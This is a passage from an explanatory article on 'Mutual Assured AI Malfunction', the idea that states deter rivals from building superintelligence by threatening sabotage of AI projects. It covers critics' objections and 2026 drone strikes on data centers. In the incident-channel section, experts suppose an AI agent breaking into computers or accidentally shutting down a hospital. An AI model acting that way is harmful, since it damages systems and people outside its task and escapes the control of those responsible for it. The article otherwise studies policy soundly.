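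The last step against AI projects themselves is a physical attack on data centers or their power plants. Hendrycks and colleagues include it because some leaders may decide that letting a rival dominate or destroy the world would be worse, but they think it is probably unnecessary. Hendrycks told Frazier that such strikes would be "pretty needless" if governments had good enough cyberattacks. States could escalate further by threatening targets unrelated to AI or through wider hostilities. Those threats would give states more reason not to race, but would also make it harder to keep the conflict confined to AI.

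The order of the rungs can vary, however. Delaney adds unattributed physical sabotage, such as a government covertly hiring criminals to damage a data center, and places it below an open missile strike. A state could then use physical force, the paper's last threshold, while still denying that it had crossed the one before. He also places the killing of leading researchers below a missile strike. The only rung he adds above the paper's highest is the use of nuclear weapons, which he thinks is much less likely than cyberattacks.

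A government that escalates gradually can show growing alarm and leave its rival time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja see value in this even if the rival refuses to back down. If the rival ignores several warnings, other governments have better grounds for believing that it means to dominate them. The rival would also have less money for research if it spent more on protection against attack.

### Measures to keep it stable

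The Cold War offers a precedent for deliberately maintaining deterrence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles, because a country that felt protected might be tempted to attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to preserve their shared vulnerability in AI for a similar reason, above all by not building fortified data centers. A rival that heard even a rumor of one could decide it had to strike before construction was finished.

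#### Announced ladders

Governments should tell each other what steps they would take against a dangerous AI project, and in what order. If both sides know that a cyberattack on a data center is a response to AI development, the victim is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war.

Yudkowsky wants exact warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as a red line, but they also think some vagueness helps. For example, American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat to act against "AGI" would be too vague, because nobody agrees on what the term covers. Governments could refine their red lines through regular talks.

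A government can announce its escalation ladder and still leave its red line unclear. A rival may then know what will happen to its project but not when. This uncertainty makes a cautious government stop early, but a bold one may keep advancing in small steps to see whether anyone reacts.

#### Sites far from cities

Nuclear planners came to prefer aiming at military bases rather than cities. By analogy, Hendrycks wants AI data centers in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people and give the victim's government less reason to escalate. He told Frazier that disabling a nearby power plant is less escalatory than a missile strike, but much more provocative if the plant also supplies a city. A remote data center would therefore also need a power supply that few other people relied on.

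#### Transparency

A government that can't tell whether a data center is running automated AI research or a chatbot service may attack the wrong one, or attack all of them to be safe. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to check for military preparations.

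Proponents of this kind of deterrence also accept a good deal of espionage as a source of transparency. Hendrycks's *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* recommends that AI companies defend themselves against terrorists, criminals and disloyal employees, but gives much lower priority to keeping out the best foreign intelligence services. He considers complete protection extremely difficult, and thinks it would slow American companies down and make rivals more nervous. This is perhaps the hardest part of the plan for a US government to accept, because if China can watch a company's network, it may also be able to steal a model from it. Theft might even reduce tensions by keeping the gap between the two countries small, but it would also give the model another owner who could lose it to someone worse.

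Deterrence would not work on terrorists, since they may have no country or data center to threaten. The paper therefore pairs MAIM with tight control of AI chips, including records of who owns them, tougher export enforcement, and cameras and inspections in data centers. Hendrycks thinks great powers could cooperate on this, as they have on nuclear material, because none of them wants terrorists to have powerful AI.

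#### Better cyberattacks

A government that can stop an AI project only with missiles must either bomb the data center or let the project continue. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to get better at disrupting AI projects with cyberattacks. They also recommend more spying, because a precise attack requires detailed knowledge of its target. In their *TIME* essay, Hendrycks and Schmidt urge the United States to expand both capabilities and to make clear that it will respond to any destabilizing AI project.

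Tools that let a country avoid using missiles, such as cyberattacks, also make it easier to attack. Leaders who would never order an airstrike on a suspicion might approve a cyberattack, so following the advice could make attacks less violent but more common.

#### Inspection by AI

Human inspectors who read a developer's code to check that the developer is obeying a limit can take its secrets home. Hendrycks suggests having an AI examine the code on site and report only a yes or a no. The other government would then learn only whether the project complied.

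This would remove a common excuse for refusing inspection, but the technology was speculative when he proposed it. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI, so neither could let the other build it alone. They would also need proof that the chips were running the code it had inspected, and that there was no second project elsewhere.

### A description of the world or advice about it

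The texts proposing MAIM differ on whether it already exists. The paper's abstract describes it as the situation AI powers are already in, an FAQ answer from the same project says it may soon exist, and the *TIME* essay expects it to "become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. If MAIM already exists, a government that races is ignoring a present danger, but if it does not, somebody has to create it.

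Delaney distinguishes descriptive MAIM, the claim that threats or attacks will prevent any one country from building superintelligence alone, from normative MAIM, the claim that governments should want this outcome and help bring it about. Someone could expect the outcome but oppose it, or think it unlikely but still recommend working toward it.

He puts the chance of the forecast coming true at about 25%, the product of three estimates: a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone, a 60% chance that China would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. These figures are one researcher's judgment, and each could be off by a wide margin, but they show how a forecast can be more likely false than true even when each of its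 steps is plausible.

Advice to follow the paper's strategy is easier to find than evidence that its description is accurate. In its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, the CAIS Action Fund, the center's lobbying arm, called the paper "a call to action" and urged policymakers to carry it out. One reader of Hendrycks's post complained that the paper presented a desired outcome as inevitable to help make it come true.

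Deterrence works only on leaders who know that others might act, so what governments say matters. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and had called for the United States to race to acquire AGI through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. A recommendation is not government policy, but the prospect of Chinese sabotage evidently did not deter its supporters. The American warnings about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure are closer to the threat that MAIM needs, though they concern attacks on things like the power grid, not the building of an AI. They may even work against MAIM, because a foreign power that disabled an American power plant to stop a training run would risk the response they describe.

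In March 2025, Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might end up and that he did not think China was paying attention to the idea yet. He had explained it to officials in Washington the week before, and reported a good reception from those who took AI seriously. His account suggests that he was seeking support for a proposal rather than describing an existing standoff. Data centers were vulnerable and governments had the means to attack them, but governments did not yet expect one another to do so.

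### One suspected training run

The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how much the two sides would need to learn. Hendrycks and Schmidt imagine China close to a recursion and the United States threatening cyberattacks on China's data centers. The reasoning is the same for any two rivals, so here A is the country with the project and B is the worried country.

A opens a very large data center. B's satellites can see it, but many such sites only serve customers, so B's analysts put the chance of a recursion there at 10%. A spy then reports that the site's researchers have stopped choosing their own experiments. The analysts think they would receive such a report 80% of the time if a recursion had begun and 10% of the time if it had not. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to 47%, so even after a striking report from a good source, B can't say that a recursion is more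 likely than not.

B demands an inspection, and A refuses. If a guilty country would refuse 90% of the time, and an innocent one would refuse 30% of the time to protect its trade secrets, the chance that A is guilty rises to 73%. An innocent country would have less to hide from an AI inspector that revealed only a yes or a no. If it would refuse that inspector only 10% of the time, A's refusal would raise the chance to 89%, so AI inspection would be valuable to B even if A turned it down.

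None of these percentages tells B what to do. A chance of 47% may justify more spying or a reversible disruption, while 89% may still be too low for a strike that kills people. Each rung also raises different questions for the two governments:

| Rung | What B needs to know | What A needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Who directs the research, and whether other sites are involved | What would alarm B enough to go further |
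| Covert sabotage | Which of the site's many computing jobs matters, and whether the damage has slowed it | Whether a failed run was a fault or a warning |
| Overt cyberattack | That the project has gone past the red line, and who else depends on the site or its power | What B objects to, and what would make it stop |
| Kinetic attack | That milder attacks have failed, who is inside, and whether the work would continue elsewhere | That B wants to end the project and has no designs on A's army or government |

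An escalation ladder gives both sides time to think only if the recursion is slow enough. Suppose that a recursion at A's site would take nine months and B notices after two. B might spend a month demanding inspection and two more finding out whether covert sabotage had worked, which would leave four for an overt attack and negotiations. If the recursion took only ten weeks and B still needed two months to notice, B would have about a week and a half left and would have to go straight to a high rung or give up.

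A would also want B to open its own data centers to inspection. Otherwise, A would have little reason to believe that stopping would do anything except let B finish first.

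## The case against relying on such threats

In the example of countries A and B, B has to learn who chooses the experiments inside a foreign laboratory, and A has to guess what would satisfy B. Critics of MAIM doubt that governments could do either in time. In their joint critique, Wildeford and Delaney consider only whether rivals would deter each other, not whether that would be desirable. Three RAND analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), responded to the MAIM paper in the month it came out. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they argued that the threat would be hard to believe, and dangerous if anyone did believe it.

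*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of war under a "threat of sabotage" regime as high. Barnett and Scher have doubts about threats between rivals that have not agreed on a rule, but they don't oppose all use of force. Both work at MIRI, and Scher later co-wrote the draft treaty that permits military attacks on AI hardware.

### A red line that nobody can point to

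AI research has no event as distinct as a nuclear attack. A company might let AIs write most of its code one year, run most of its experiments the next and propose most of its new ideas the year after. Its rivals would never see a single change that seemed worth going to war over. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem, after the tactic of taking so little at a time that the other side never has clear grounds to respond.

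Abecassis, writing for MIRI, adds that AI systems improve at many things at once. A model that is better at programming for paying customers is also better at AI research. Its developers can't predict exactly how good it will be, and they can improve it after the main training run with further tuning and added software. A red line around dangerous abilities would therefore forbid much ordinary product development, while one around recursive self-improvement would come very late, when the developer might be close to a decisive weapon.

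Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. Laws that require "reasonable" conduct still restrain people, and they consider tax law, which avoids such vague terms, particularly fragile. Delaney argues that although nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, Russia would probably be bolder if its incursions always went unpunished.

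Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a line doesn't have to be precise. But in law, a court decides what was reasonable and its ruling binds both parties, whereas each rival in AI would judge its own case. Radar can also record the moment an aircraft crosses a border, while two governments could look at the same laboratory in good faith and disagree about whether it had crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja define a recursion as fully autonomous research, so a developer could claim it had not crossed the line if a few people approved the AIs' proposals.

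Hendrycks and Khoja also answer the complaint that their red line comes too late, saying that inspections would let governments agree on earlier lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but it needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that governments could instead threaten projects over something outsiders can see, such as the construction of a large underground data center. They could treat a refusal to admit inspectors the same way. That would avoid the circularity, but governments would attack some countries that were hiding only trade secrets.

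### What outsiders can see

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that MAIM relies too much on counting chips, computing power and data centers. Better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much, and none of them is visible in satellite images. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply to Arnold.

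Barnett and Scher point out that rivals may get early warning and a chance to interfere if a dangerous ability requires a large new training run, but may get neither if it requires only a little extra training of an existing model.

Governments can also mistake harmless activity for a threat. Arnold imagines the United States watching China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. A government that fears missing a breakthrough has reason to act on weak evidence like this, and a rival that knows this has reason to attack first. Rehman and colleagues warned that the two sides would study each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

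Arnold also expects governments to mislead each other by tightening secrecy and perhaps spreading false reports that make their programs look less advanced. He thinks China's progress is harder to monitor than America's because Chinese laboratories are more difficult to infiltrate, although their practice of publishing models gives outsiders some view of their progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. Governments would spy on each other, misread what they found and panic even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. Announced escalation ladders and inspections would at least give such a government other options to try before war.

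This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that abandoning MAIM would remove the danger, but a weaker one to Arnold, because a government can't escalate against a project it hasn't noticed. The commenter who defended MAIM conceded that limited visibility makes it less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter did not think this mattered much while laboratories had terrible security and there were few leading data centers, but expected it to need attention eventually.

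### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A threat is credible if the target believes its rival is able and willing to carry it out. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the RAND critique that neither the United States nor China would be able to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could prevent the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would dispute the claim about targets, since they consider leading AI projects easy to disrupt.

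China's willingness to carry out such a threat is harder to establish. Wildeford and Delaney cite the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might therefore prefer some risk of American domination to some risk of nuclear war. American leaders who expected them to reason this way would continue developing AI. They might also continue because they mistook a serious threat for a bluff, since, as Delaney notes, China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

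Attacking data centers would also violate what governments regard as normal, since they treat training an AI model as lawful business and firing missiles at a company's buildings as an outrage. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM could hold only if governments came to see a large enough training run, or even the construction of a large data center, as an act of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that change. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that governments accepted it once they understood nuclear weapons. They also say that intelligence agencies and military cyber units need little excuse to spy on rival AI projects and prepare attacks on them, because this is already their job.

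That seems true of the preparations, but the attack itself would need the approval of a national leader, who has more to lose than the cyber unit. Barnett and Scher observe that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime. They also mention American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program and American ones on North Korea's. These are better precedents for MAIM, though neither country could threaten the United States as China or Russia can. Norms may well change as Hendrycks and Khoja predict, but a recursion could begin before the norms change.

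#### Losing a project or giving it up

Even a believable threat may not deter a government from racing. Rehman and colleagues argue that a government that stops its AI program is essentially no better off than one whose program is sabotaged, since both end up without it. Under the inequality given earlier, a government races if (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pL*. If they are right, *L*, the loss from a ruined project, is close to zero, and racing is the better choice unless sabotage is almost certain to work.

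They overstate the point a little. A government whose project is sabotaged loses the billions it spent, and might also lose machines that it needs for other things. But these losses are small compared with the power to dominate the world, which MAIM's supporters think is at stake.

Abecassis borrows a distinction from military theorists between deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that it will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that retaliation would outweigh the benefits of success. MAIM relies mainly on denial. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, where people play the governments involved, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries but stopped neither. He admits that this is a small sample. But if sabotage only causes delay, the threatening government has to add punishment, such as attacks on targets unconnected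 with AI, and this raises both *L* and the risk of war.

Sabotage may also become less effective over time. Barnett and Scher ask whether a country could keep sabotaging data centers, since each attack reveals a weakness that the victim can then fix.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this point, but they still see value in MAIM if a determined rival presses on, because the cost of protection would slow it and it might choose less dangerous research methods. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a way to slow a rival, but a much weaker reason to expect the rival to stop. They do believe, however, that no government would race regardless of the consequences if it expected such a strong response.

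### What a country gets for stopping

A threat to attack a country if it races works only if the country expects to be left alone when it doesn't, and the country has to be more confident of this when sabotage is less reliable. Suppose again that *V*, the value of superintelligence, is ten times *L* and that sabotage would succeed 91% of the time, so that racing is very slightly worse than holding back. Now suppose that rivals might attack the country even if it holds back, out of suspicion or by mistake, and that it would lose *L* then too. If the chance of such an attack is more than 1%, the country does better to race. If sabotage would succeed 95% of the time, that chance would have to exceed 45% before racing was better.

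It also has to trust that its rivals will not build superintelligence once it has stopped. Delaney finds it hard to imagine what the United States could promise beforehand that would bind it after it had become all-powerful, when no other country could punish it for breaking its word. He mentions the possibility of training American AIs to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build an AI without that safeguard. China would need a way to verify that the training had been done properly, and the United States might not want to accept this limit on its power. But Delaney thinks that a China frightened enough to attack would probably also be willing to restrain its own AI development in exchange for American restraint.

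Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the United States would want the bargain. It would have to give up a chance to make the world more democratic and accept the present balance of power. Any president who negotiated under a Chinese threat would face accusations of giving in to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose verification as the answer to the problem of trust. They believe that governments would rather have some view of, and leverage over, each other's projects than race blindly, and that the threat of sabotage would give them a reason to build inspection systems they would otherwise put off. They add that wary governments would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations, which is a fair challenge to anyone who wants an agreement without threats.

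Working inspections would solve much of the problem, but the threats would begin before inspections were in place, when trust was lowest and mistakes were most likely. Rehman and colleagues also object that the threats are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja call them self-defense, arguing that the country seeking total dominance is the real aggressor. But a country that only wanted safer or more profitable AI would face the same threat, and it would not see itself as an aggressor.

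### Keeping thieves out and letting rivals in

According to Barnett and Scher, MAIM would require the main AI projects to be secure enough to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but insecure enough for rival governments to watch the work and sabotage it.

Supporters accept this in principle, which is why Hendrycks gives low priority to keeping out the best foreign intelligence services. Delaney likewise advises people who favor MAIM to avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. But it is difficult to keep security strong enough to stop criminals and still weak enough to let those services in. A criminal gang may find next year the same weakness that Chinese spies can use today, particularly if AI makes hacking easier. Companies also have commercial reasons to improve their security, and no government can easily tell them to stop while foreign agents can still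 get in.

Spying on a project is also hard to separate from stealing its secrets. Arnold warns that the access a government needs to monitor its rival would help it copy the rival's work and speed up its own. The commenter who defended MAIM was less troubled by this, calling theft arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That makes sense if the gap is the only danger, but if governments could also lose control of the AI, theft would leave two that might do so instead of one.

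Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in 2025 that security at most laboratories was "remarkably lax", which they offered as evidence that states could see what they needed to. But MAIM also requires laboratories to keep out criminals and terrorists, and laboratories that are so easy to enter may not. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections can eventually supplement espionage. If governments came to rely on inspections alone for information, companies could fix the weaknesses that spies use, but states would still need a way to carry out sabotage.

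### If there is no sudden leap

Some critics think the danger is too uncertain, or too gradual, to justify planning attacks. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, over a longer period than its enthusiasts suggest. It would arrive unevenly, because AI may advance quickly in some fields and slowly in others, such as biology, where causes are tangled and discoveries need testing. If so, a country would not suddenly find itself defenseless, and there would be no moment when an attack could save it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly compares the competition to a marathon rather than a sprint to a finish line, with the country that spreads AI through its economy most effectively doing best.

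Wildeford and Delaney give more specific reasons to doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate the others. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model. A country might also protect its nuclear weapons well enough to retaliate against an opponent with much better AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond by again citing a recursion, which they say most leading AI companies are planning. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how a temporary lead might become a lasting advantage. They argue that governments can't base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong.

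Companies' plans are reason enough for governments to take the possibility of a leap in AI capabilities seriously. They are weaker grounds for threatening attacks, because they are evidence of what companies intend but only weak evidence of how well it will work. A strike does harm whether or not the leap would have happened, so the less likely the leap is, the harder a strike is to justify. This uncertainty does much less to weaken the case for cheap precautions such as better intelligence.

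Mazarr admits that leaders act on what they believe, and that a government that expected a sudden leap might attack even if no leap was coming. He reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect to fall far behind soon. That makes a Chinese attack seem less likely for now. It also suggests that American leaders have little reason to fear Chinese sabotage of an AI project, although MAIM depends on that fear.

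### What the critics would do instead

The critics don't agree on an alternative. Barnett and Scher want an "off switch", by which they mean the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, followed by a halt. They compare this with sabotage threats, with a US government project to win the race, and with light regulation of private companies:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian or otherwise harmful order |
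|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of two researchers who already favored a halt. The low risk of war in the top row assumes that the great powers have agreed. Such an agreement would be hard to reach, and Barnett and Scher concede that a halt is not politically feasible now.

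Barnett and Scher's plan and MAIM are closer than the table suggests. Barnett and Scher say that sabotage threats could become more stable if countries allowed monitoring and lengthened the breakout time, the time a country would need to get dangerously far ahead in secret. Countries could lengthen it by dismantling data centers and chip factories, much as navies scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Abecassis would likewise move the red line to an earlier stage, the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily than research. That would meet many of the objections about visibility, but it would delay some of AI's benefits. Someone would still have to enforce the limits, and MIRI's draft treaty also relies on military force as a last resort.

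Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, gather better intelligence, keep pace with each other, and make their societies harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose discouraging conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mueller co-wrote the original RAND critique. Both proposals would protect data centers that Hendrycks and Khoja want to leave vulnerable. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's confidence that it could survive an attack and retaliate, so countries that feel secure have less reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja think a heavily protected race would cause panic. Mazarr's advice looks better if progress is slow, while Hendrycks and Khoja's looks better if a country might suddenly pull ahead behind its defenses.

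Wildeford and Delaney also describe a harsher option, without recommending it. The United States could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its AI projects and hide their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear coordination on red lines and escalation.

Governments have begun to talk to each other, on a much smaller scale. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government's matching announcement, which uses the term AI instead. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom,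 points out that the White House gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share.

Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal with accidents and attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such events, and then the two would have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A quick warning could keep the affected country from mistaking it for an act of war.

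In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and Chinese governments were establishing a channel on AI and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Comparing test methods would reveal much less than letting foreign inspectors into a data center. Successful recursive self-improvement is not an accident, so a government that wanted to keep it secret would have no reason to report it through the channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

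## What wartime strikes have done to data centers

Supporters of MAIM say outsiders can easily disrupt an AI project, while critics such as Abecassis expect sabotage to slow a project but not stop it. Before 2026, neither side had much evidence of what happens when a drone or missile hits a modern data center. According to Microsoft, Russia aimed some of its first cruise missiles at Ukrainian government data centers in 2022, but such attacks became a regular part of war only in 2026. The Conflict and Environment Observatory's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by October 17, 2026, and notes that more followed.

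Iran, Russia and Ukraine struck data centers in ordinary wars, to hurt an enemy's economy or retaliate for an earlier strike. These cases are still useful evidence of how badly a strike damages a site and how long the owner needs to recover, because a drone does the same damage whatever the motive. Most of the details come from owners, who may understate the damage to reassure customers, or from the attacker's sympathizers, who may exaggerate it.

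### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computing power. A drone also came down near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS confirmed all of this the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the companies that run the largest data centers.

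*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes AWS as saying that the strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and that in some cases firefighting caused water damage. Computers could therefore fail even if no explosion reached them. In Bahrain, where the drone missed the building, AWS lost part of its service to what it called a localized power issue.

A machine that has lost power may work again as soon as the power returns, but one that has burned or flooded may never work again. Both look like an outage from outside, so an attacker can't tell whether a site will be down for a day or a year, and the owner may need weeks to find out. On March 3, AWS reported progress at the UAE sites but warned customers that recovery would take a long time because the damage was physical.

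#### Why the backup zones failed together

AWS sells its customers protection against the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers with separate power, cooling and networks. A region's zones are some distance apart, but within 100 kilometers of each other so that data can pass between them almost instantly. If one zone fails, the others take over its work.

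This works well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once. If each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is about 0.03%. That calculation doesn't hold for attacks, because an enemy that can reach one zone can probably reach another 50 kilometers away and may choose to attack both on the same morning.

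The March 1 strikes put two of the three zones in the UAE out of service, and one of those in Bahrain. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told the Associated Press that Amazon could lose a single data center without much trouble, but that losing several might leave too little capacity for all the work. That is roughly what happened in the UAE, where the ride-hailing company Careem, the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and three of the country's major banks reported disruptions.

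This attack mainly affected users in the Gulf, whereas earlier software faults at AWS had taken down websites around the world. AWS had 39 regions and advised its customers to move their work out of the Middle East. A bank could do this, though it was a nuisance and an expense.

#### What Iran meant to hit

Iran's reasons for the strikes are less certain than the strikes themselves. Its Revolutionary Guard Corps said that it targeted the Bahrain site because AWS does computing there for the US military. AWS declined to comment. An American contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that the US government keeps its more sensitive work in separate facilities, though some contractors' data might have been at the damaged sites. Oddly, Iran also gave this explanation for the one site that, by AWS's account, it had not hit directly.

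*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, says it is highly likely that Iran chose the UAE sites deliberately. Iran had been hitting other targets in the Gulf quite precisely, and a data center is a large target. But the institute's researchers think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using these buildings. They suggest that Iran wanted to frighten foreign investors, send a message to companies that work with the US military, and disrupt daily life.

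Iran could accept that uncertainty because it gained something from hitting almost any large American data center. A government enforcing a halt on AI would have to know much more about what the machines inside were doing, because it would gain nothing from hitting the wrong building.

#### Six months later

Iranian drones struck Amazon's facilities in Bahrain again in April. On September 15, more than six months after the first attack, AWS told customers that it could not restore some of the data they had stored in the two countries. According to the company, the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*).

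Accounts of the loss differ. The Council on Foreign Relations says it covered data held only at two of the damaged facilities. The independent Russian news outlet Meduza reports a larger loss in *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, which goes through AWS's statement zone by zone. It says data was lost in one UAE zone and every zone in Bahrain, and that recovery was still unfinished in the other two UAE zones. If Meduza is right, customers in Bahrain who had spread their copies over several zones lost them all, unless they also had a copy in another country. One of the UAE zones with unfinished recovery was not among the two that went offline on March 1, so the problems must have spread after the first morning.

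AWS also said that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, so customers recovered much faster than the data centers did. Six months is a long outage, but it doesn't show how quickly Amazon could have rebuilt if it had been desperate to, because the company had plenty of capacity elsewhere and little reason to hurry new equipment into a region where Iran was still threatening to attack. A government that had lost its only large AI site would probably work much harder to reopen it.

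### Stargate UAE

Iran also threatened a much larger AI project in the UAE, though no published report describes a hit on it. The UAE-US AI Campus, announced in 2025, was to have five gigawatts of capacity on about ten square miles near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners at a cost of about $30 billion. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to start up in 2026.

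In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its location, which had not been public. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the map was accurate. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran had already attacked during the war.

Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, published on September 11, cites six people familiar with the project. Four of them said the campus would now probably become a network of data centers spread across the country. Officials were also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, extra power and cooling systems, and underground construction, with the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with some added protection.

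None of this is official. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision or what the changes would cost. In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that the first phase was continuing but that its progress was unclear. The same month, Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guard Corps, warned that Iran could attack AI facilities across the region if the fighting resumed.

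If the sources are right, a threat alone changed the design of one of the world's largest AI projects and made it less effective. Every additional site needs its own grid connection, generators and cooling. The National points out that a dispersed campus may also be slower at large training runs than a single one with the same number of chips.

But the UAE kept the project, and its first plans were to protect it with concrete and interceptors. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid this response, since they want AI data centers to stay vulnerable. The case is limited evidence of how governments would react to threats meant to restrain AI, because Iran was threatening an ally of the United States and had made no demand about AI. The Emirati government could not have satisfied Iran by letting inspectors in or promising to train smaller models. Still, it is the one known case of a government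 deciding what to do about a very large AI site under threat of attack.

### Three hits on Yandex

Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centers on September 23, 2026. By early October, it had damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. The companies included web hosts and telecommunications companies, and their customers ranged from local businesses to a well-known site for pirated films. Russia called the campaign a "mandatory digital detox".

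Ukraine answered by attacking Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine as well as taxi, food delivery, payment and cloud computing services. The first drones hit the company's data center at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on October 8 and started a large fire. Drones hit a site in Kaluga, southwest of Moscow, the next day and another near Vladimir, east of Moscow, on the night of October 11.

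*Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports Yandex's account of the damage: operations at Sasovo had "completely halted", part of the equipment in Kaluga was out of action, and the Vladimir site was entirely offline. After the first strike, it was somewhat unclear whether Yandex was the target, because the Sasovo data center occupies part of an old machine-tool factory whose owner supplies the defense industry. Two more hits on Yandex within three days made an accident very unlikely, and Ukraine described the strikes as retaliation for attacks on its own data centers.

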